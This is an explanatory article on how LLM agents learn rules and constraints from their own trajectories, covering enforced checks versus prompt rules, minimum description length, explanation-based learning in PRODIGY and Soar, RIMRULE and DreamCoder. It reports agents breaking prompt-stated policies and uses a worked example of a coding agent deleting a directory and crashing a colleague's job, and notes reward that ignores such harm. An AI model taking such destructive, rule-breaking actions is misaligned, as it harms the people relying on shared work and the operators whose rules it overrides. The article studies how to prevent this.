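# How AI agents learn behavioural constraints from their own experience

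## Agents, experience and constraints: the basic ideas

Software agents can learn from records of their past tasks. An agent might save a warning about an action that broke something, or the solution to a hard problem. Some of these lessons are constraints, which forbid or require an action in stated circumstances. Constraints are hard to learn from experience because many different constraints are consistent with the same few past events. Some are so narrow that they will never apply again, and others are so broad that the agent could hardly work under them.

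Most of the agents discussed here run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text. There is no standard definition of an agent, but *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) simply defines one as an LLM that can use tools. At each step, the model either calls a tool (such as a database query or a shell command) or replies in words. When it calls a tool, the surrounding software adds the output to the model's input for the next step. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including its observations, actions and outcome.

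Reward is a number that scores an action or a whole attempt. *Skill-Pro* (2026) combines states, actions and rewards in a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice, in which the agent acts in a given state, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The reward reflects only what somebody decided to score. If only the tests count, a coding agent that passes them all but destroys a colleague's files still gets the full reward.

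The literature uses overlapping terms for what an agent learns from its trajectories. Here, an abstraction is a general pattern drawn from several cases, without the details of each case. A rule is an if-then statement, in words or code, that an agent can consult or a program can enforce. A skill is a reusable procedure for a class of tasks. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a skill four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that produces the actions, a condition for when it ends, and an interface for the agent to call it. A constraint can be part of a skill, either in one of its conditions or in its instructions, but then it binds the agent only while that skill runs.

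A library is a stored set of such skills. It is part of the agent's external memory, which is text or code kept outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and added to the model's input when needed. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes skills, which are what the agent can do, from declarative knowledge, which is what it knows. Skills are less sharply separated from tools. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) classes the same Python function as a tool if somebody gives it to the agent, and as a skill if the agent proposed it and keeps revising it from its trajectories.

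### Prohibitions, obligations and enforcement

Constraints can be prohibitions or obligations. In an airline benchmark that Hong and colleagues examined, the agent must not cancel a booking once the passenger has flown any part of it. In a benchmark for in-car assistants, the assistant must list the details of the action and get the user's explicit consent before calling certain tools.

The difference between prohibitions and obligations matters when someone checks compliance. An agent breaks a prohibition when it makes the forbidden call, and a program can intercept that call. If an obligation has no deadline, there is no particular moment at which the agent breaks it. Engineers therefore tend to block later actions until the obligation is met, as in "block all other tools until the user has logged in", which in effect turns it into a conditional prohibition. Some obligations are harder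 to convert. According to Hong and colleagues, for example, simple program checks probably cannot enforce a fixed sequence of steps unless the designer splits the agent into separate stages.

A second distinction is whether a constraint is text that the model reads or a check that a program runs regardless of what the model produces. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules of the first sort "Pretty Please" prompts, since they guide the model without any guarantee. Hong and colleagues examined three benchmarks, covering customer service, in-car assistance and medical records, and judged that ordinary program checks could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. When those enforceable requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents violated them in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the setting. On the customer-service benchmark, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs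 with violations from 52% to 20%. Neither model is current, and newer ones may well do better, but a lower rate still leaves some violations. The program checks removed a large class of violations without reducing the share of tasks completed, perhaps because a blocked agent learns at once that it has to try something else. An LLM wrote the medical policy, so its mix of requirements may not resemble what a hospital would impose.

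Enforcement has a drawback that matters for learning, because the check needs a condition that code can evaluate. For example, the benchmark has a rule against offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest an enforceable substitute that blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This is narrower than the rule the company wrote, since a customer who explicitly asks in other words would still be blocked.

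Many systems mix the two kinds. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes guards that stop a request before the agent starts reasoning about it, and playbooks that only add instructions to the model's input. The guards test for keywords first, but they rely on an LLM to pick which one applies when several guards with triggers in ordinary language match a request. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, similarly lets users attach shell commands as hooks that always run at fixed points, or use a model-based hook where the decision needs judgement.

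### The learning loop

An agent that learns from experience repeats a cycle: it acts, records what happened, receives feedback, extracts a lesson and stores it. In a later task, the agent retrieves the lesson or a check enforces it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes this cycle for an agent whose model weights never change.

When task τₖ arrives, a retrieval step R selects context from two stores, the past trajectories Mₖ and the abstractions Sₖ, up to a budget B:

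Cₖ = R(τₖ, Mₖ ∪ Sₖ, B)

The model takes that context as input and produces a trajectory eₖ, which ends in an outcome yₖ. The agent adds the triple (τₖ, eₖ, yₖ) to its stored trajectories. A synthesis step φ then turns a subset H of the stored trajectories into a candidate lesson, s = φ(H), and an update step appends the candidate, merges it with an older entry or drops it.

Two of these steps can be unreliable for constraints. Retrieval returns only a limited amount of material, and a prohibition it misses has no effect on that task, however well worded. An enforced check does not have this problem. The other step, φ, has to determine which details of the past mattered, and Wang and colleagues point out that a rule that succeeded in one task may depend on conditions that are absent from the next. Li reports that many systems also require a candidate to pass an admission test before it enters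 the library. For a function, this can be an ordinary unit test, but a written lesson is usually tested indirectly, by checking whether later tasks go better. That method suits prohibitions badly because their benefit is that an accident does not happen.

The lesson can live in text, in code or in the weights. The comparison below draws on Jiang and colleagues and Li.

| Where the lesson lives | Inspection | Correction | Main weakness |
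|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Anyone can read it | Edit the sentence | The model may interpret it in several ways |
| Code | Readable, and open to ordinary testing | Edit the lines and test again | It breaks when the files or interfaces around it change |
| Weights | Only by probing the agent's behaviour | Further training | Nobody can point to the lesson or lift it out |

The table simplifies correction. Deleting a mistaken sentence leaves in memory the trajectories that the agent produced under its influence, and the synthesis step may draw the same mistake from them again. Storing a constraint as code also doesn't enforce it. An agent with a stored function that cleans up a directory safely may still be able to run the bare delete command instead. To enforce the constraint, a check has to stand between the agent and the tool.

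### One failure, four rules

Suppose a coding agent deletes a project's build directory, the folder that holds the compiled files, to compile the project from scratch. A test job that somebody started an hour earlier is still reading from that directory, so the job crashes. The trajectory contains the command, the path and the error, and the feedback is that the deletion broke the job. At least four different lessons are consistent with this evidence.

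| Next situation | "Never delete this directory" | "Never delete build directories while a job runs" | "Check for running jobs before deleting" | "Never delete anything" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same directory, a job is using it | Forbids | Forbids | Permits after a check | Forbids |
| Same directory, nothing is running | Forbids | Permits | Permits after a check | Forbids |
| Another project's build directory, a job is using it | Permits | Forbids | Permits after a check | Forbids |
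| Another project's build directory, only an unrelated job is running | Permits | Forbids | Permits after a check | Forbids |
| A running job's data folder | Permits | Permits | Permits after a check | Forbids |

The first rule permanently blocks harmless cleaning of the original folder, yet lets the agent repeat the accident in a neighbouring one. The second doesn't specify which jobs count, so on a shared server, where some job is nearly always running, it comes close to a permanent ban. The third is an obligation, and every entry in its column is the same because it requires a check without saying what to do with the result. A model that reads this rule will probably infer that it should wait if it finds a job, but a program that enforces it literally will run the check, find the job and allow the deletion. The fourth rule prevents every repeat of the deletion but lets the disk fill up,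 and it may still not stop an agent from moving or overwriting the directory.

The agent cannot tell from the accident alone which of these rules is right, since each of the three prohibitions would have blocked the deletion and the check would at least have revealed the job. Later experience might help, but mainly if the rule is too narrow, because then another accident will happen sooner or later. If the rule is too broad and the agent obeys it, the agent never performs the harmless deletion that would have counted against the rule, so someone else has to notice that the disk is filling up.

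### Choosing by length

One general answer to the problem of choosing among hypotheses that fit is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards. It starts from the observation that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, takes a string of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001 from beginning to end. One line of program prints it. For 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the string. In its simplest form the principle picks the hypothesis H that makes the following sum smallest for the data D:

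total length = L(H) + L(D given H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the number needed to write down the data given that hypothesis. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, L(D given H) equals −log₂ P(D given H), so likely outcomes take few bits and unlikely ones take many. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to write down, while a polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point but has many coefficients. The smallest total of L(H) and L(D given H) usually comes from a curve of intermediate complexity.

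The example of the deleted directory gives a less reassuring result. Suppose the agent's record holds 200 deletions, one of them harmful, and each prohibition counts as a prediction that whatever it forbids would have done harm. Listing an exception to a prediction takes 8 bits, because 8 bits are enough to number any of the 200 cases.

- "Deletions are harmless" takes next to nothing to state and has one exception, so the total is about 8 bits.
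- "Never delete anything" is just as short but wrong 199 times, which costs 1,592 bits.
- "Never delete build directories while a job runs" might take 40 bits to state, with no exceptions if the record contains no harmless deletion of that kind.

After one accident, the shortest description is that deletions are harmless except for, say, number 137. This records the event but doesn't generalize from it. The 40-bit rule becomes the shorter description only after the sixth accident of the same kind, when listing the exceptions takes 48 bits. Minimum description length (MDL) doesn't account for damage, so a designer who wants a constraint after the first accident has to add something else, such as an explanation of why the job crashed or a separate penalty for harm.

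The figure of 40 bits is also made up. Grünwald concedes that L(H) can be large under one code and small under another, so the simple version of MDL risks becoming arbitrary. Later versions avoid this for many statistical models by designing one code for a whole family of hypotheses. Doing the same for rules in English about file systems seems hard.

A shorter rule that fits the record can be expected to hold in new cases because there are few short rules and an enormous number of long ones. Some long rule will fit any record, so a long rule's good fit is weak evidence. When one of the few short rules fits a long record, coincidence is a much less likely explanation. Grünwald quotes the objection "What good are simple models of a complex world?" and replies that preferring simplicity is a strategy for small samples, not a claim that the world is simple. But his argument concerns future data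 from the same source, and an agent that moves to another company's servers has changed its source. Whether simpler rules hold better in new cases is even less settled for large neural networks. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a live debate before presenting its own formal bound.

### What a record of successes leaves out

Compression can only work on what the record contains. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a method for agents that operate websites, applies a minimum description length (MDL) objective to its skill library, minimising the length of the skills plus the length of the shortest programs that reproduce past successful trajectories. It also removes skills that no recent successful trajectory used, unless another skill calls them. This is sensible for learning how to succeed, but the same objective would count against a stored prohibition.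 A prohibition that works leaves no action in the trajectory, so storing it would lengthen the library without shortening any of the programs.

*SkillZip* (2026), which compresses the text of skills, guards against a similar problem. Its method may not delete a rule merely because it appears only once, or merge clauses that look identical but apply under incompatible conditions. It gives preserving all of a skill's requirements, including those for rare conditions, as much weight as shortening the text.

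This problem is not limited to one objective. A successful trajectory shows one way to complete the task, but not why the agent did not take other actions. Those actions may have been dangerous or useless, or the model may never have generated them as options. In the example, the agent can learn how to delete things from the 199 harmless deletions, but not that a running job makes a difference. If the reward covered only the task, some of the "successes" may even contain violations.

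Failures carry the missing information more directly, so Wang and colleagues treat them separately. Their system draws reusable action patterns and plans from successful trajectories. It draws guidance about what to avoid from failed ones, comparing each with a successful trajectory where one exists. Comparing a run that deleted the directory during a job with one that waited for the job to end narrows the possible lessons far more than either run does alone. Successes can also provide evidence of constraints if we know roughly what the agent stood to gain by acting otherwise. For example, if deleting the directory would have saved an hour every day, and careful engineers with the same access never did it, that is evidence of a rule against deleting it.

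## Deriving rules by explaining failures

After one accident, the coding agent that crashed a test job had four candidate rules and no good way to choose among them. Minimum description length would have favoured a general rule only after the sixth accident, but an explanation of the crash can narrow the choice after the first. Anyone who knows that jobs crash when their files disappear can see that the crash depended on the job reading from the folder, not on the folder's name.

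Explanation-based learning (EBL), a family of methods from the 1980s, automates this reasoning. A program takes one case, uses general knowledge to prove why it turned out as it did, drops the details that the proof did not use and keeps the rest as a rule. In *Explanation-Based Learning* (1989), Minton, Carbonell and colleagues call the approach analytical and knowledge-intensive. Inductive methods, by contrast, start with little knowledge and look for what many examples have in common.

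### From a proof to a rule

An EBL program needs four inputs: a target concept to learn, a training example of it, a domain theory made up of general rules and facts, and an operationality criterion, which restricts the finished rule to terms the program can use directly (Chaudhry and Holder, *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*).

In one example, the concept to be learned is a cup. The domain theory defines a cup as an open vessel that is stable and liftable. Further rules reduce these properties to simpler ones. For instance, an object is stable if it has a flat bottom, and liftable if it is light and has a handle. The training example is a light red object with a flat bottom, a handle and a hollow that points upwards. The proof that it is a cup never uses its colour, so the learned rule accepts cups of any colour.

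The same procedure works on the deleted directory. Suppose that the target concept is "an action that crashes somebody's job" and that the theory contains two general statements:

- Deleting a directory removes every file in it.
- A running job crashes if someone removes a file that it still has to read.

The proof then has two steps. The agent deleted the directory, so its files disappeared. The test job was running and still had to read some of them, so it crashed. Neither step depends on the directory's name, the fact that it held compiled files, who started the job or what the agent was trying to do. The program drops these details and replaces the particular directory and job with variables. The resulting rule is "if a running job still has to read files in a directory, do not delete that directory".

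This rule avoids the main faults of the four candidates. Unlike a rule about build directories, it protects a running job's data folder, and it permits deletion while only an unrelated job is running. One accident is enough because the two general statements supply what the agent would otherwise have to learn from further accidents.

The operationality criterion causes some trouble, though, because an agent can list the files a job has open now but usually cannot tell which ones it will open in ten minutes. A usable rule has to replace "still has to read" with something the agent can check, such as whether the job has any file in that directory open. This substitute will miss some jobs and protect others needlessly.

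### Search control in PRODIGY and Soar

Much of the early evidence about EBL comes from PRODIGY, a planner that Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton conceived as a test bed for learning. *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) illustrates the planner with a drill press. Every action has preconditions and effects. For example, a twist drill can make a hole only in a part that already has a guiding spot, and only a spot drill can make the spot. PRODIGY works backwards from the goal. At each decision point it makes a choice, such as which subgoal to pursue, which action to use or which objects to use it on. If a choice fails, the planner backtracks and tries another. All of this happens in simulation, so even a disastrous sequence of actions does no damage.

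The planner PRODIGY learned control rules to avoid time-consuming backtracking. *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules* (Minton and Carbonell, 1987) describes how it learned them by explaining solutions, failures and interactions between goals, using a theory of both the domain and the planner itself. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), which assesses Minton's 1988 book on the system, explains that the form of each rule depended on what had happened. PRODIGY learned to prefer a choice that had succeeded and reject one that had failed. If every option but one had failed, it learned to select the remaining one. If achieving one goal had undone another, it learned only to prefer a different order, because some conflicts of this kind are unavoidable. For example, a planner that has to put block X on block Y, and Y on Z, should place Y first, since moving Y later would undo the work on X.

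Rejection rules are the closest of these to prohibitions. The tutorial slide *Learning Search Control Rules with EBL* gives an example that a 1995 planner by Kambhampati, Katukam and Qu learned by explaining its own failures. Under this rule, the planner must not roll an object to make it cylindrical if the plan needs the object to be polished and it did not start out polished.

But a rejection rule forbids choices that cannot reach the goal, and dangerous choices often can reach it. Deleting the build directory, for example, gets the project compiled but can crash other people's jobs. PRODIGY would have explained the deletion as a success and learned to prefer it, unless somebody had made the safety of those jobs part of the goal or added "crashes a job" as a target concept. Its design allowed new target concepts, but somebody would have had to think of the harm before adding one to cover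 it.

Soar, a problem solver that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the same decade, learns in a similar way through chunking. When Soar's existing rules do not determine what to do next, it reaches an impasse and sets up a subgoal to resolve it. Once the subgoal produces a result, Soar traces it back to the pre-impasse facts it depended on. It then stores a new rule, called a chunk, with those facts as conditions and the result as its action. The trace serves as the proof, so the chunk omits facts that the reasoning did not use. The next time the same facts hold, the chunk fires and the impasse does not arise.

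A learned rule that produces an immediate answer can also pre-empt better reasoning. In *On the Masking Effect*, Tambe and Rosenbloom study this problem in a simulated world where an agent has to hide or reach a destination, and they connect it to overly general learned rules. They propose filtering rules at retrieval, using approximate conditions under which each rule should not apply.

### Only as sound as the theory

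If a theory is wrong, the rules derived from it can be wrong too. The second statement in the directory example is not always true on Linux, where a program that has already opened a file can keep reading it after someone deletes it. An agent relying on that theory would wait for jobs that the deletion wouldn't affect. The theory is also incomplete, because moving the directory can crash a job as well, and a proof about deletion doesn't cover moves.

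Zito-Wolf argues that PRODIGY's method needs a complete and correct domain theory, and that it can only restate what the theory already implies. He applies the same criticism to Soar's chunking. Etzioni's *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* provides evidence for it. His program STATIC produced control rules by analysing the definition of a problem space, without learning from solved problems, and it matched PRODIGY's learned rules in every problem space that Minton had used. In those domains, experience apparently served mainly to show which consequences of the theory were worth writing down. An agent on an unfamiliar company's servers, by contrast, has no such theory to begin with.

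Even a correct theory does not determine how broad the rule should be. *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge* points out that a single example usually has many proofs, some of which lead to much more general rules than others. EBL finds the weakest sufficient conditions only for the proof it has. In the directory example, the theory might also contain the statement "test jobs need their project's compiled files". A proof that used this statement would produce a rule covering only test jobs and build directories. The agent still has to choose among proofs, though this is easier than choosing among rules that fit one accident.

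Some failures have no useful proof. In the 1995 planner, most failing branches ended because the search reached its depth limit, which does not show that a choice was wrong. Similarly, running out of time or budget does not show that an agent chose wrongly.

### Minton's utility problem

Minton found that a learned rule can be correct and still make the planner worse. The planner has to check the rule's conditions every time it might apply, including all the times it does not. With enough rules, the checking takes longer than the search it replaces. This is the utility problem, which Minton (1988) examined in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*. PRODIGY's answer was to estimate the value of each rule with a formula that Chaudhry and Holder reproduce:

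utility = (average savings × frequency of application) − average match cost

Here the savings are the search time the rule saves when it applies, the frequency is the probability that it applies when the planner checks it, and the match cost is the time each check takes. Suppose a rule saves 40 milliseconds when it applies and takes 3 milliseconds to check. If it applies in one check out of ten, its utility is 40 × 0.1 − 3 = 1 millisecond per check, so the planner should keep it. If it applies in one out of twenty, its utility is 40 × 0.05 − 3 = −1 millisecond per check, so the planner should discard it, even though the rule is equally correct in both cases.

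Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred problems from three domains, which were stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The system first learned rules from training problems, then measured their utility on further problems, and was finally tested on problems of increasing difficulty. Zito-Wolf reports that it typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules it solved problems two to three times as fast as without them, and almost as fast as with hand-written rules. In two of the three domains, PRODIGY also beat a method that stored useful sequences of actions as single steps.

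Most of the rules that proved useful came from failures or conflicts between goals, and fewer came from successes. Zito-Wolf gives two reasons for caution about the support this seems to offer for learning constraints from failures. PRODIGY's selection of examples restricted learning from success more than learning from failure, and Minton did not report how many rules of each type the system generated before it discarded some. Etzioni's work suggests a further explanation. Proofs of success in these domains tended to be recursive, meaning they applied the same reasoning repeatedly, and EBL has difficulty turning such proofs into effective rules. The advantage of failures may therefore come partly from the choice of domains.

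PRODIGY sometimes misjudged the utility of both good and ineffective rules, because the ineffective ones could dilute the savings it credited to the good ones. *COMPOSER*, a later system built on the same planner, replaced these estimates with a statistical method that added rules by hill-climbing, using a random sample of training problems. Chaudhry and Holder's much simpler approach was to keep every rule from a few training problems and then stop learning. In the domains they studied, the system solved problems fastest after fewer than five training problems, and learning more rules made it slower. The number of rules may therefore matter about as much as which rules are kept.

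Whether a system keeps a safety constraint depends heavily on what it counts as savings. Suppose a check for running jobs prevents an accident once in 10,000 deletions, and each accident would waste an hour of a colleague's time. The check saves an average of 0.36 seconds each time it runs, far more than the few milliseconds it takes. PRODIGY counted only search time, so it would find no savings and drop the check. Even a designer who counts the harm has to estimate it in advance, because a working constraint prevents the accidents that could be measured.

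### Explanation without a theory: RIMRULE

Few agents that use a large language model have anything like PRODIGY's domain theory. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof with a comparison between a failed trajectory and a correct one. The language model that makes the comparison supplies the general knowledge. The comparison produces a written rule for the agent's prompt, and the agent's weights stay unchanged.

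RIMRULE first runs an agent on a set of training queries, without any rules or examples. It keeps the trajectories that end in a wrong answer or stop early because of tool errors, and pairs each with the correct trajectory for that query. A language model then looks for the reasoning errors that caused the failure. It has to ignore errors that merely follow from earlier ones, such as a wrong birthday that resulted from identifying the wrong person. Each rule addresses one root cause, which the model labels as a mistake in breaking down the task, choosing a tool or filling in a tool's arguments. The model is instructed to write each rule in if-then form, without details specific to the query or the tool.

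In one example, the agent had to count certain letters in the first name of the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. It queried the genealogy tool for the grandfather directly, and the tool found no data. Under the resulting rule, the agent should resolve the intermediate relationships first, such as by finding the mother and then her father. The rule leaves out the names and the letter counting, just as the rule about the cup left out its colour.

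RIMRULE has no proof that a rule is correct, so it tests each rule on the failure that produced it. It adds the rule to the prompt, runs the query again, and keeps the rule only if performance improves. If the improvement is partial, the model proposes further rules until the agent succeeds or the model finds nothing more to fix. A separate check requires each rule to have a clear if-then form and limits its length.

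Rerunning the original failure with the new rule is a useful test, but much weaker than a proof. The rule may fix that failure for the wrong reason, because almost any change to a prompt can alter what a language model does. The test also requires a task that is safe to repeat. For the directory accident, that would mean recreating the directory and the running job in a sandbox.

### Symbolic forms and retrieval

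RIMRULE then translates each rule into five fields: domain, qualifier, action, strength and tool category. A language model proposes vocabularies of permitted values after reading batches of rules in different random orders, and RIMRULE adopts the most compact one. With a fixed vocabulary, two wordings of the same idea should receive the same symbolic form, so a rule's length can be measured consistently.

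RIMRULE also uses these forms for retrieval. It translates a new query and its available tools into the same vocabulary, filters out tool-use rules whose scope does not match those tools, and ranks the remaining rules by similarity. Rules about breaking down tasks always pass the filter. The agent then receives the highest-ranked rules in ordinary English. On Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, retrieving rules by their symbolic forms gave 31.1% accuracy on one benchmark and 56.6% on another, compared with 29.4% and 54.1% when retrieving them by their original wording.

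However, the translation into symbolic form loses a lot. Under one of the sample rules that Gao and colleagues print, the agent should use a search or browsing tool, not one that finalises a reservation, when the user wants to explore options. This is practically a safety constraint for a booking agent, but it has the same symbolic form as a rule about preferring general web search to news search. The ranking cannot distinguish them, although the filter on available tools might help. Both rules are labelled "mandatory", but the label enforces nothing because the agent still receives the rule as text.

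Some sample rules also call for different approaches to similar tasks. Under one, the agent queries each family link in turn to find a maternal grandfather, while under another it resolves a paternal grandfather directly and avoids redundant intermediate relationships. Each rule may well have fixed the failure it came from, perhaps because the tools differed, but the rules do not describe that difference clearly enough to show when each applies.

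### Pruning by description length

The candidate rules overlap and are often too specific, so RIMRULE uses a minimum description length (MDL) objective to choose a smaller library. It minimises the usual sum, L(H) + L(D given H), where H is now a library of rules and D a set of n failures. Here L(H) is the total symbolic length of the rules, multiplied by a number α that determines how much length matters. If the library corrects k of the n failures, the second term is

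L(D given H) = −[k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln((n − k)/n)]

This is the amount of information needed to record which failures the library corrects, measured in nats, the equivalent of bits for natural logarithms. For 100 failures, the values are as follows.

| Failures corrected | Cost of the data, in nats |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 80 | 50.0 |
| 75 | 56.2 |
| 50 | 69.3 |
| 20 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 0 |

The program starts with the full set of candidate rules and can either remove a rule or generalise a rule about one tool to a whole category of tools. It accepts an edit only if the total falls. Suppose the current library corrects 80 failures and would correct only 75 without one of its rules. Removing that rule raises the data term by about 6.2 nats, so the program removes it only if the rule's length adds more than that to the total. With α at 0.5, the program would keep a rule of 10 symbolic tokens,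 which adds 5 nats, and remove one of 14 tokens, which adds 7.

In the table, a library that corrects 20 failures has the same data cost as one that corrects 80, and a library that corrects none has a data cost of zero. This is because the formula measures how predictable the results are, regardless of whether they are good. A list with 80 successes and 20 failures is as easy to compress as one with 20 successes and 80 failures. Taken literally, the formula therefore makes an empty library the best one, because it takes no bits to write down and has a data cost of zero.

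Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say the search never reaches it in practice. The program starts with a library that already performs well and makes one small edit at a time. From there, an edit that loses corrections sharply increases the data cost, so the program rejects it and never reaches the other side of the curve.

The reply is sound if the starting library corrects well over half of the failures. Near half, losing corrections barely increases the code length. With 100 failures, going from 55 corrections to 50 adds only about 0.5 nats. Below half, losing corrections shortens the code, and going from 45 to 40 saves about 1.5 nats. RIMRULE may not always start with a library that corrects well over half. Without rules, Llama 3.2 answered 26.5% of the random test queries correctly on ToolHop, one of the two benchmarks. If it did about as badly on the 392 training queries,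 it failed roughly 290 of them. To correct more than half of those, the 72 rules RIMRULE generated would have to fix many failures besides the ones they were derived from.

Still, the program removed only five of the 72 rules and accuracy rose, so no collapse occurred. Choosing α by the accuracy of the resulting library also gives some protection against this. A more direct solution would be to fix the expected success rate in advance. If the code always assumes that 90% of failures will be corrected, the results of a library that corrects 80 out of 100 take about 54 nats to encode, and those of a library that corrects 20 take about 186.

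D contains only failures, which is a more serious gap for learning constraints. The objective does not count queries that the agent used to answer correctly and now gets wrong because of a new rule. For example, a rule against deleting build directories might tell the agent to compile into a fresh folder instead. The rule would prevent every accident of that kind, but the objective would not count the harmless cleaning it also prevented. The edit that widens a rule from one tool to a whole category increases this risk. Gao and colleagues warn that learned rules could overgeneralise, and recommend that people inspect and revise them.

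### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tools

ToolHop questions require several tool calls, while the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) used in the main experiments tests the choice of a single call from many tools. For each benchmark, Gao and colleagues used a random test set and a second set whose tools never appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.2.

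| Stage | ToolHop, random | ToolHop, unseen tools | ToolHop, rules | BFCL, random | BFCL, unseen tools | BFCL, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 26.5 | 35.1 | 0 | 50.1 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Candidate rules | 27.6 | 42.1 | 72 | 54.8 | 47.6 | 151 |
| After MDL pruning | 31.1 | 43.1 | 67 | 56.6 | 48.5 | 121 |

The pruned libraries were smaller and performed better in all four tests. Pruning with the MDL objective also worked better than asking a language model to merge the rules, which scored 27.5% on ToolHop's random set and 52.1% on BFCL's. The merged BFCL rules did worse than the unmerged candidates. A model that shortens rules without testing them may remove conditions that mattered.

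The gain on unseen tools suggests that the rules apply beyond particular tools, but the test sets are small. ToolHop has 51 queries with unseen tools, so its eight-point gain amounts to about four more correct answers. On BFCL, the gain of 3.5 points is about five answers out of 143. Gao and colleagues report standard deviations of only one or two points, but a different selection of queries could have shifted the results by more than that.

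With the rule library, the agent scored 43.1% on ToolHop's unseen tools and 48.5% on BFCL's. Showing it similar training examples, a common alternative to rules, gave lower scores of 37.9% and 46.6%. Without rules, a fine-tuned model, whose weights had been changed by further training, scored 38.5% on ToolHop's unseen tools, below the library's score, but 58.7% on BFCL's, well above it. Adding rules to the fine-tuned model improved its score on every test, by about four to seven points.

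In a smaller experiment that comes closer to learning constraints, RIMRULE learned four rules from 90 training examples of multi-step BFCL tasks. Two of them require the agent to identify and satisfy an action's preconditions before carrying it out, which is the same type of obligation as "check for running jobs before deleting". Accuracy on unseen tools rose from 46% to 60%, a gain of about seven queries out of 50. Gao and colleagues did not test the rules separately, so it is unknown how much those two contributed.

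Since the rules are text, one model can use a library derived from another model's failures. The next table gives accuracy on the random test sets.

| Model using the rules | ToolHop, no rules | ToolHop, Llama 3.2's rules | ToolHop, GPT-4o's rules | BFCL, no rules | BFCL, Llama 3.2's rules | BFCL, GPT-4o's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 26.5 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 50.1 | 56.6 | 52.4 |
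| GPT-4o | 58.1 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 71.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| Llama 4 | 73.8 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| o1-mini | 53.2 | 57.4 | 56.1 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 77.9 |

Gao and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, and 15 of the 16 comparisons show one. The exception is GPT-4o on ToolHop with Llama 3.2's rules, where accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.4%. This drop is within the reported variation, so it is better described as no gain than as a loss. GPT-4o did improve with rules from its own failures, so Llama's rules may have addressed mistakes that GPT-4o rarely made. Similarly, Llama 3.2 gained much less on BFCL from GPT-4o's rules than from its own.

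Llama 3.2, GPT-4o and o1-mini date from 2024 and Llama 4 from 2025. Newer models probably make fewer of the errors that these rules correct, so they may gain less from the rules, even if the method still works.

RIMRULE's need for correct trajectories is harder to avoid. The benchmarks supply one for every training query, but an agent that has crashed a colleague's job has only a record of its actions and a complaint. Sometimes it will later complete a similar task safely and can compare the two attempts. Otherwise a person has to write down what the agent should have done, and that correction already contains much of the lesson. Gao and colleagues suggest that an agent with only a reward could propose several rules and keep whichever raises the reward most, but they leave this to future work. For constraints, the reward would have to fall when the agent causes harm, because otherwise RIMRULE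 would have no failure to explain.

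## Compressing past solutions into a library of functions

Failures often make up a small part of an agent's record. In the example of the deleted directory, 199 of the 200 deletions did no harm, so RIMRULE would have no failures to explain in them. Library learning instead looks for pieces of code that recur in successful programs and stores them as functions that later programs can call.

A function is worth storing if it is used often enough to save space overall. Suppose the same six-symbol expression occurs in five programs. Writing it out each time takes 5 × 6 = 30 symbols. A function might need a seven-symbol definition and a two-symbol call in each program, which makes 7 + 5 × 2 = 17 symbols. If the expression occurred in two programs, the function would still save one symbol, taking 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 instead of 12. If it occurred in only one, the function would take 7 + 2 = 9 symbols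 instead of 6, so the learner should not store it. This is the minimum description length (MDL) sum again, with the library as the hypothesis and the programs as the data.

### DreamCoder's cycle

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built this kind of compression into a system that learns to write programs. DreamCoder starts with a few basic functions and a set of tasks. A task usually consists of examples of inputs and outputs, such as several unsorted lists with their sorted versions, and the system has to find a program that fits them. It repeats three phases, which Ellis and colleagues name after waking and sleeping:

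1. **Waking.** The system tries candidate programs in order of their estimated probability and keeps up to five that solve each task.
2. **Abstraction.** It rewrites these solutions in equivalent forms to find parts that they share, and adds the most useful parts to the library as new functions.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains a neural network to predict, from a task's examples, which functions the solution will need. Half of the training material comes from the solutions found while waking. For the other half, the system assembles random programs from the library, runs them to create new tasks and solves those.

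The next waking phase searches with a larger library and a better-trained neural network to guide it. The invented tasks matter because DreamCoder typically has only 100 to 200 real ones, too few to train a network of this size.

The abstraction phase has an explicit objective. Let x be a task, ρ a program and L the library (L no longer stands for a length here). DreamCoder looks for the library that maximises

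P(L) × ∏ₓ max P(x | ρ) P(ρ | L)

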